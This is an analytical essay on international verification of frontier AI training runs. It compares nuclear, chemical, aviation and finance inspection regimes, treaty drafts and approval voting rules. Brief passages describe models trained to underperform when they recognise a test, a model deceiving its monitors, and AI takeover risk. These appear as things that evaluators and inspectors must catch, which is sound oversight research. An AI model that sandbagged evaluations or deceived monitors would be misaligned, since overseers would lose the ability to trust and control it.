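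The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American officials can test them without asking, as they did with DeepSeek. The leading American models are closed, so a Chinese laboratory can put questions to the public versions but can't remove their safeguards or fine-tune them freely. Joint testing would therefore give China access it lacks today, while the United States would gain mainly from seeing unreleased Chinese models and how their developers train them.

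### Giving both laboratories the same model

Two laboratories could find out how far to trust each other's measurements by testing the same model without seeing each other's results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already compares national laboratories by sending them identical samples. For AI, the natural sample is a model with public weights, because neither country would have to reveal its secrets.

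A neutral institute, perhaps Singapore's, could prepare several copies of such a model. It might leave one unchanged, train another to have a hidden but harmless ability, and train a third to perform badly when it recognises a test. Each laboratory would receive the copies under code names, with the same deadline and compute budget. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its own report before seeing the other's results, so that it could not change the report later. The institute would then reveal how it had altered the copies, and everyone could see which laboratory had detected the changes.

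To decide whether two scores really differ, the laboratories could use a ratio that is common in other fields of measurement:

E = |a − b| ÷ √(Uₐ² + U_b²),

where a and b are the two scores and Uₐ and U_b are their margins of error at 95% confidence. A ratio above 1 suggests that the difference is more than chance. Suppose the American laboratory finds that the model breaks into a network in 45 of 100 attempts, and the Chinese laboratory finds 30 of 100. The margins are about 9.8 and 9.0 percentage points, so E is 15 ÷ 13.3, or 1.1, and the laboratories should look for a difference in their methods. With only 20 attempts each and the same percentages, E would be about 0.5, and they could not tell a real difference from luck.

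The reference model could also help to expose favouritism. Neither government gains much from the result for a public model with no application at the gate, so a difference in its scores should come mostly from method. Suppose the American laboratory's danger scores were 5 points higher than the Chinese laboratory's on the reference model, but 20 points higher on a new Chinese model. The additional 15 points would need another explanation, such as bias. But the American laboratory might also be better at eliciting dangerous capabilities from that kind of model, which it could show by letting the Chinese laboratory repeat its method.

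A good result on the reference model would show that a laboratory is competent, but not that it reports honestly. A laboratory that knows it is being tested can do its best work and still go easy on its own country's developer a month later. It might also hold back during the test, because finding a deeply hidden ability would show a rival how good its methods are, and an intelligence agency might prefer its laboratory to look mediocre.

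## What could an international body do itself?

An institute that prepares reference models for two rival laboratories doesn't need access to an unreleased frontier model. An international body could do far more of the certifying, and existing proposals differ mainly in how much it would do. Suppose again that an American developer applies to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Role | What the body would do about the application | What it would have to see | Closest precedent |
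| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certifying states | Nothing, because it would already have judged whether American oversight is sound | Laws, budgets, staffing and some past decisions | Audits of national aviation regulators |
| Reviewing evidence | Read the American test results and object if they look weak | Full test records | Checks on national nuclear accounts |
| Running tests | Test the model with its own staff or with laboratories it chooses | The model without its safeguards | Chemical weapons inspection |
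| Approving runs | Grant or refuse the run | All of the above, plus the training plan | None. In 1946 the United States proposed an authority with such powers over nuclear energy, but the Soviet Union opposed it |

A body with one of the heavier roles would be harder for developers and governments to mislead. But it would also need more experts, see more secrets and take more control away from governments.

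### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for the lightest role. It proposes an International AI Organization that would agree minimum standards with national regulators and then certify states, which it calls jurisdictions. The organisation would check whether each state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. In one version, each state would license training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would send their plans to the national regulator before training. The organisation would monitor companies itself only as a service, mainly for states too small to build their own regulator.

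Certified states would enforce the agreement through trade. They would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states or to sell those states AI chips. To be certified, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan, the punishment would start by default, and governments would have to act to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, others might follow and the stronger version of the agreement could collapse.

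Much of this approach comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, but national regulators act on its standards. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 for falling short of them, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

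The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, relies on peer review. Experts from other countries read a country's laws, then visit to judge whether the laws achieve 11 defined results. Such visits would be valuable at a compute gate, because a state could have a good law but nobody able to test a model. FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" or "black list". Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

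Powerful countries are less likely to face penalties. In 2016, FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest of four ratings for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never put it on its lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. Most of the world also seems unlikely to refuse products made with American AI, since so many companies already depend on it.

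The plan does protect secrets well. Trager and colleagues think the leading companies' methods would probably leak if an international body examined them closely, so they leave that work to national regulators. The international auditor would read statutes and staffing plans, which contain little worth stealing. But at present the auditor would have to fail every state, because none requires a developer to get approval before a large training run.

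### When one bad certificate is enough

Certifying states works in finance partly because the financial system can survive mistakes. Denmark and Estonia both took part in peer reviews, yet between 2007 and 2015 Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled about €200 billion of payments for foreign customers, and many of those payments were suspicious. The damage was serious, but prosecutors and regulators could deal with it afterwards.

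At a compute gate, one false pass might lead to a model that nobody could recall. Suppose the regulators in certified states are very good and wrongly pass a model only once in every 100 approvals. Over 20 approvals, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

An audit of the state would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If the auditors re-examined five past approvals in full, they would have about a 5% chance of finding a false pass. Even a flawless audit would measure only the regulator's general quality, and the regulator's next decision could still be wrong.

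For example, the United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding its MCAS flight-control software.

Enforcement through trade also comes late. Trager and colleagues give the example of Britain stopping all flights to Sharm el-Sheikh airport in Egypt in 2015, after a Russian airliner that had just left the airport crashed in the Sinai desert, killing all 224 people on board. This protected later passengers, but banning imports from a state that had approved a disastrous training run would protect nobody if copies of the model were already spreading.

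Audits of states could still be used to decide which countries were fit to take part in a gate, and they would expose a regulator with no staff or no legal powers. They suit the proposal's broader aims, which include addressing harms such as biased algorithms, where regulators can learn from mistakes. But when a decision has to be right the first time, someone outside the country would need to check the decision itself.

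### Agencies that would inspect companies or approve runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, while the international agency would set common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and in time send inspectors. It would also help countries share in the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

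The incentive to join would be access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a state could not escape the agreement by stockpiling them. Belfield also points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

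Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its training, which needs expensive machinery and a lot of electricity. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute showed that they have.

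The chip agreement would also give the agency little power over the United States, where companies design most of the leading chips. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of spying, the existing chip controls and general hostility. An agency without China might do useful work, but it could not reassure China and the United States about each other's training runs.

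Under the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), states would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would themselves regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, with measures such as outside audits. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency that could adjust both limits. The agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely.

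That clause amounts to a compute gate with a single very large step, and it has two weaknesses. The draft does not define compelling evidence. It also makes the agency responsible for research on highly powerful AI, aimed at learning to control it. The staff who judge whether the world is ready might therefore be judging their own work, and might want to continue it. An international body that builds models has some of the same conflict of interest as a company that certifies its own models.

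The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes the largest role for an agency, which would approve both deployments and new training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters. At a common ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP), or 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰). Eight modern chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could do it in under 11 hours. An agency that had to approve every such run would spend most of its time on students and small companies, so its limit would have to be far higher.

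PauseAI would allow training of models beyond the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 (which it defines partly as 10²⁵ FLOP) only if developers could guarantee safety. No existing test can provide that guarantee, and PauseAI itself warns against relying fully on tests. In practice, the rule would ban such training until the science changes. Its supporters may want that, but an examiner could not approve a next step that carried a small remaining risk.

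### How nuclear inspectors divide the work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Plant operators measure the material and keep records. A national or regional authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts, take measurements of their own and install seals and cameras. For each accounting period they calculate

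material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

The IAEA compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The accounts always contain some error, and at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

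The division of labour keeps the agency fairly small, because its staff don't have to keep every plant's books. Each year in the early 2020s, IAEA staff carried out about 3,000 inspections and other field checks and spent about 14,000 days in the field, on a regular safeguards budget of about €150 million.

In the European Union, the regional authority is Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves. The agreement that followed, signed in 1973, lets the IAEA use Euratom's findings but requires it to make independent measurements. Inspectors from the two organisations then did overlapping work at the same plants. In 1992 the organisations agreed to share equipment and, where possible, to have one inspector do a task for both,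 with each still drawing its own conclusions.

Brazil and Argentina found an arrangement that may suit rivals better. Both had run secret nuclear programmes under military governments. In 1991, after several years of mutual visits, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It draws on close to 100 inspectors, about half from each country. Most work for national nuclear bodies and join ABACC for particular inspections. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement it signed with ABACC and the two countries in December 1991.

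Each country's own experts therefore check the other's plants, so neither has to trust a foreign institution's competence. The experts also have a reason to be thorough. A joint American and Chinese bureau could work the same way, with an international team repeating some of its tests for the benefit of other countries. But the comparison makes the AI case look easier than it is, because Brazil and Argentina had already decided they did not want an arms race, and neither stood to gain a lasting lead over the other from one lenient inspection.

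Brazil also had secrets to protect, and in 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels to keep inspectors from seeing the design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let its inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections but not the centrifuges. They could still measure the uranium that went in and came out. Anthropic refused to show METR the architecture of its models for similar reasons, though an evaluator has no equally reliable way to measure what comes out of a model.

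The system's worst failure was missing work that states hadn't declared. For years, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places that a state hasn't declared. An AI agency that tested only the models submitted to it could make the same mistake.

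### How chemical samples reach two laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors but relies on national laboratories for the hardest chemistry. If inspectors send samples away, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must analyse them. The approved list for environmental samples has had roughly 20 laboratories in recent years, and a separate list covers blood, urine and tissue.

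Laboratories must pass proficiency tests to get on the OPCW's list and stay on it. The OPCW normally holds two environmental proficiency tests a year, in which laboratories receive samples containing undisclosed chemicals. They have 15 days to report what they find, and must support each identification with at least two different techniques. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there. To get on the list, it needs three good results in a row (three As, or two As and a B). Listed laboratories that later do badly face suspension or removal.

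An AI agency could copy most of this by using reference models as its samples, including unaltered ones so that a team could not pass by calling every model dangerous. Requiring teams to use different techniques would help even more. If each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a hidden ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same prompts and tools, both could miss it close to 20% of the time.

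The main change from chemical testing would be to send the testers to the model, because a thief could use a model's weights but would gain little from a chemical sample. The agency would also have far fewer laboratories to choose from, most of them in states with a stake in the result.

Russia disputed the OPCW's findings after the 2018 nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples in March and sent them to designated laboratories. On April 12, about three weeks later, the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different substance, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to check that the laboratories were working properly.

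Russia never accepted the findings, but many other governments did, and they had better grounds for doing so than Britain's word. An AI agency could hope for a similar outcome. Testing blind samples in two laboratories cannot persuade a government determined to reject the result, but it makes that government's objections less convincing to others.

### Where the comparisons fail

Part of nuclear accounting carries over to AI because compute can be measured. Inspectors could compare how much work a data centre's chips were able to do in a month with how much its operator declared. But a centre with 100,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, so an accounting error of just 10% could hide an entire run at the example's 10²⁵ limit.

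Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a model's danger can't be measured as an amount. Any competent laboratory would get the same weight for eight kilograms of plutonium, and it will be just as dangerous next year. A model that looked safe in March may look dangerous in June because somebody found a better way to prompt it, fine-tuned it or gave it new tools. Inspectors can also subtract one stock of plutonium from another, but there is no way to combine a 30% success rate at hacking and a slight tendency to deceive into a single total. And if a dishonest state copies a model, the original stays intact, so inspectors have no missing material to detect.

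Chemical weapons are better defined than dangerous AI abilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the substances of greatest concern and limits their quantities. For example, each state may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous group, for permitted purposes like research. A laboratory can compare a sample with a known substance. An AI examiner often has to decide which abilities count as dangerous as well as whether a model has them, and the next model may have an ability that nobody has listed.

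The greatest political difference from the IAEA is who accepts inspection. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers chose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. At a compute gate, the United States and China would be inspected first. Trager and colleagues observe that the great powers share an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI partly conflict.

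The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging, because the United States and Russia both let inspectors watch them destroy their declared stocks. But they had agreed to give up those weapons, and neither intended to build a more powerful version next. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused others of cheating.

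### Staff, money and speed

An international body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. A senior specialist in the UN system earns perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 a year, mostly tax-free. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, and sometimes millions. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years to avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy, so it regularly loses people it has trained.

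Money should not be the obstacle. The earlier estimate was 20 person-years for ten applications a year. Doubling it to allow for repeated tests gives 40 specialists, who would cost $40 million at $1 million each, about a quarter of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. To pay that much, the founders would have to exempt the agency from UN pay scales, as governments did with the World Bank.

Compute for testing is affordable too. Fine-tuning a model with 1% of its training compute, or 10²³ FLOP in the example, would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost about $175,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. An agency would probably have more trouble finding trustworthy machines near the model than paying for them.

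An international body could borrow experts from governments, but that has gone badly before. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent and paid by member states. In 1999, American newspapers revealed that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraqi communications. When the UN set up a successor, it made the inspectors UN employees. An AI agency with borrowed staff would face the same suspicion, with more reason, because so few countries could lend it useful experts. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

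States can also reject particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group that worked in Iran. The IAEA's director general condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement let Iran make it. A similar right at a compute gate would let a state remove the few inspectors who understood its developers' methods.

An international body's largest contributors can put pressure on it. In April 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, pushed to remove its director general, José Bustani. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, although they had unanimously reappointed him two years earlier. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A fixed fee on every application would make an AI agency less dependent on money from its largest members, but members could still vote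 out its director.

Speed depends mostly on access. In Salisbury, where the British government wanted the inspectors, the OPCW took three weeks. After a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on April 7, 2018, its team could not enter the town for two weeks, and its final report took almost eleven months. AI companies released several generations of models within 2026, so an examination as slow as the one in Douma would describe a model that its developer had already replaced. But a developer waiting for approval at a gate would want to let the examiners in.

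### What existed in late 2026

No international organisation can yet perform any of the four roles for frontier AI. The UN has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which all 193 member states can take part. The panel assesses published research and does not test models. When it presented its first report in July, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. As Tanner and colleagues report, the panel's mandate lasts three years, and the Dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

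The panel could help with the test standard, since it offers governments a single account of the evidence. Making it a certifier would put that role at risk, because every refusal would antagonize someone. The Dialogue includes many countries, but many of them are new to discussing AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that 111 of the countries at its July session had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

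China is building a separate institution. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed in Shanghai on July 16. The organisation will be based there. Its published aims include promoting cooperation and making AI safe and fair, but not inspecting developers. American companies would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from a Shanghai-based body unless Washington agreed.

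Company leaders called for more practical measures at the UN Security Council on September 23. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

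The Paris Call of November 9 goes furthest on testing. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also commit to being able to shut down their models, even during training. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text creates no body to decide when that is. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By November 23, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

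Also on November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include independent and credible oversight, and common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

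That timetable for a framework would be very fast by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model for today's full inspections until the early 1970s. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

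## Whose approval should be required, and what happens when the approvers disagree?

Suppose an American institute, a Chinese institute and an international team review the American developer's application to pass a compute gate and go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Two approve and one refuses. The states would need to have agreed beforehand on what happens next, because once the votes are in, each will prefer the rule that gives the outcome it wants.

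The simplest rule is to let one signatory decide, probably the developer's own government, while the others advise. A unanimity rule lets the run begin only if every reviewer approves, which gives each one a veto. Under majority rule, two approvals out of three are enough. Instead of voting, each reviewer could estimate the chance that the run leads to a catastrophe, and the run could go ahead if the average was below an agreed limit.

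### How often each rule would go wrong

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI evaluators make these mistakes. Suppose each of the three reviewers wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under the unanimity rule, a dangerous model gets through only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a single mistaken reviewer can stop a safe model, and the chance of that is

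1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Under majority rule, a dangerous model passes if two or three reviewers are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The same calculation for a safe model, with 0.1 in place of 0.2, gives 2.8% false refusals.

The choice between unanimity and majority rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In 1,000 applications, 100 of them for dangerous models, unanimity would produce about 10 fewer false passes than majority rule and about 219 more false refusals. It is the better rule if a false pass is more than about 23 times as bad as a false refusal. Anyone who thinks a false pass could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while a false refusal mostly delays a project by a few months, will choose unanimity. However, a state whose safe projects are often refused may leave the agreement.

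These results depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases shared evidence misleads all three reviewers, perhaps because they all rely on the developer's report or all use prompts that fail to bring out a hidden ability. In the other 90% they make independent mistakes as before. False passes under the unanimity rule then rise to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%.

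| Who must approve | False passes, independent errors | False passes, shared evidence misleads everyone in 10% of dangerous cases | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Two out of three | 10.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| All four | 0.2% | 10.1% | 34.4% |

When reviewers share their evidence, requiring a fourth reviewer's approval barely reduces false passes and makes false refusals more common. With three reviewers, halving the share of cases in which the evidence misleads everyone, from 10% to 5%, would cut false passes to 5.8% without causing extra refusals. Adding a second team that tests the model with its own methods would therefore improve the gate's decisions more than adding another official who reads the first team's report.

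Reviewers may also vote according to their interests. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested voting rules in a much simpler setting, where several parties share a decision-making model and each can propose changes to it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, two parties passed a change that did not affect them but harmed a third. Under a unanimity rule, the parties all accepted one change that broke as many cases as it fixed, and when the data contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated trials. Majority rule at a compute gate could likewise let two states approve a run whose dangers fell mainly on a third.

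### Averaging estimates of risk

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for a monthly limit on existential risk would require the government to weight outside assessors' estimates the same way for every company. The government then couldn't protect a favoured company by giving that company's critics less weight.

The group's example risk limit of about 1% a month is based on rough assumptions. The group assumes that developers working at full speed would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. It also assumes that the chance of AI irreversibly taking over in the process would be 75% without regulation, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about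 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40). The group accepts that this limit is in one sense enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Risk estimates carry more information than votes, since a reviewer who thinks the risk is 0.01% and one who thinks it is 0.9% would both vote yes. They also reward a company for becoming safer, because it could get a lower estimate by choosing a less efficient training method whose results people can understand better, or by withdrawing a model it has caught misbehaving.

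But the result depends on the kind of average. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%, the ordinary average is about 1.6%, and the company exceeds the limit even though two of the three think it is well below. The median, or middle estimate, is 0.5%, so the company passes. Using the median here amounts to a majority vote on whether the risk is below the limit. Using the ordinary average is closer to requiring unanimity, because estimates can't go below zero, so one assessor who reports 3% or more can stop a company alone.

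The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its scheme could be abused. A hostile government could use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas a limit on compute applies to every company equally. The group also sees a problem in defining the catastrophe. If assessors count only a very late sign of an AI takeover, such as a billion deaths, governments may lose the power to intervene long before it appears. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer. METR's report on four companies, the closest existing example of such an assessment, gave no numerical estimates of risk.

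The group expects choosing assessors to be harder for the United States and China together than for the American government alone. The two countries would also have to agree on how to weight the assessors' estimates. If each country appointed assessors with half the total weight, either side's assessors could push the average to the 1% limit by reporting a risk of 2%. In a dispute, averaging would then work much like giving each country a veto, except that a government could present its refusal as a technical estimate.

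### Two vetoes in MIRI's draft

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto. Article IV requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The article doesn't require them to give reasons or meet a deadline. If the treaty's technical body pauses a run, the pause lasts until the body considers the run safe.

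Article III puts an executive council above the technical body, with the United States and China as its first members. The council can act on its own initiative only by consensus, so if the members disagree, nothing changes. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

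An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power more widely. It proposed a council of 15 states, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If the council could not reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. A meeting needed only ten members, so six votes could have overruled both the United States and China.

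By the arithmetic of the earlier example, 15 independent reviewers deciding by majority would wrongly pass a dangerous model only 0.4% of the time. But few of the 15 states could test a frontier model themselves, so most would vote on someone else's evidence. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council on political grounds, arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent. They leave room for more members, but each new one would bring another veto. If five members each independently refused 10% of safe models, together they would block 41% of them.

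Mutual vetoes work well during a halt because disagreement leaves the halt in place. If inspectors wrongly refuse a run, the damage is limited because the run is below 10²⁴ FLOP. During a staged resumption, however, a wrongful refusal would delay a frontier model and perhaps a whole country's AI industry.

The draft has no procedure designed for such a resumption. The technical body could propose a higher compute limit, subject to either country's veto, or the council could amend the treaty by consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open: years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a consensus among researchers that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions mostly describe the state of the world,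 and an inspector could not confirm them by testing a 10²⁵ model. States would have to turn them into narrower criteria for each gate in a series.

The vetoes could also block precautions. Read literally, Article III lets either country veto any decision of the technical body, including an order to pause. If the technical body stopped an American run because the model had started deceiving its monitors, Washington could restart the run. An emergency cut in the compute limit would end after 30 days if one country refused to extend it. At a gate, states could reverse these rules and keep a stop in force until both countries agreed to lift it. But a rival could then abuse the stop, so people outside both governments would need to review it regularly.

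The draft's general procedure for disputes would not solve this. Under Article XI, a state accused of breaking the treaty has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the complaint goes to the executive council. In a dispute between the United States and China, the council could act only if the accused country agreed.

### Silence, appeals and emergency stops

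MIRI's two versions also treat an unanswered application differently. Under Article IV of the earlier one, a run could begin if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, and states could appeal against excessive delay. That rule might be tolerable for small runs, but at a compute gate an overworked office could let a frontier run begin by missing a deadline. The later draft requires written approval, so a run cannot begin while its application is unanswered.

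*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes the same cautious approach. At each checkpoint in a single national AI project, development would stop until the project had made an affirmative case that the next stage was safe. But at an international gate, this approach would let a state block a rival simply by not answering. One remedy would be to let a reserve panel take over an inspector's vote if the inspector had neither approved nor given reasons for refusing after, say, 60 days.

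AI chips might one day enforce the default themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in security hardware that follow rules with an expiry date. New rules would need the agreement of a set number of approvers, such as three out of five. If the rules expired without being replaced, the chips would fall back on a stricter baseline, which might let them run existing models but not do research on new ones. The paper suggests that an approver's power to block the industry could even be desirable, because AI development would then need the consent of every major stakeholder. It also suggests that states might accept not having a veto if they could choose the baseline over new rules they disliked. But it expects that major states would still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

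An appeal can correct some of the false refusals that unanimity causes. In the illustrative example, suppose a refused developer may apply once more to a fresh panel of three, whose errors are independent of the first panel's. False refusals fall from 27.1% to 7.3% (0.271²), while false passes rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, which is still much lower than under majority rule. Unlimited appeals would let a developer with a dangerous model keep trying until a panel made a mistake. After five attempts, the chance of a false pass would be about 4% under unanimity and 42% under majority rule. Developers who lose an appeal should therefore need new evidence or a changed model to apply again.

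Developers have a strong reason to appeal refusals, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to appeal approvals. Unless approval must be unanimous, a reviewer who voted no should be able to demand a second review before the run starts. Otherwise, appeals would correct only mistaken refusals.

Stopping a run should require fewer people than starting one, because a single engineer may be the first to notice trouble. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause. At a gate, one inspector might be allowed to stop a run for 72 hours while a panel examined the evidence. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for that long would waste about $18 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. That loss is small compared with a catastrophe, but an inspector who stopped the run every week could do serious economic damage. States could suspend an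 inspector's power to stop runs after a panel had judged several of that inspector's stops unfounded.

### Bargaining in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project's longer scenario leaves disagreements between governments largely to negotiation. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because the existing safety arguments depend on studying a model before release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the two countries and their partners ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. While they negotiate, each country can destroy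 the other's AI chips if it is willing to lose its own.

The critic objects that agreements normally exist to leave less to bargaining, and that governments would want to know how they would settle disputes before making their economies so vulnerable. The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight. A tie-breaking rule that satisfied Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

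One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice, but would gladly adopt a better scheme if someone proposed one. The writer argued that open research and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on today's situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself make governments less willing to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are coming, whereas the warning about a dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree.

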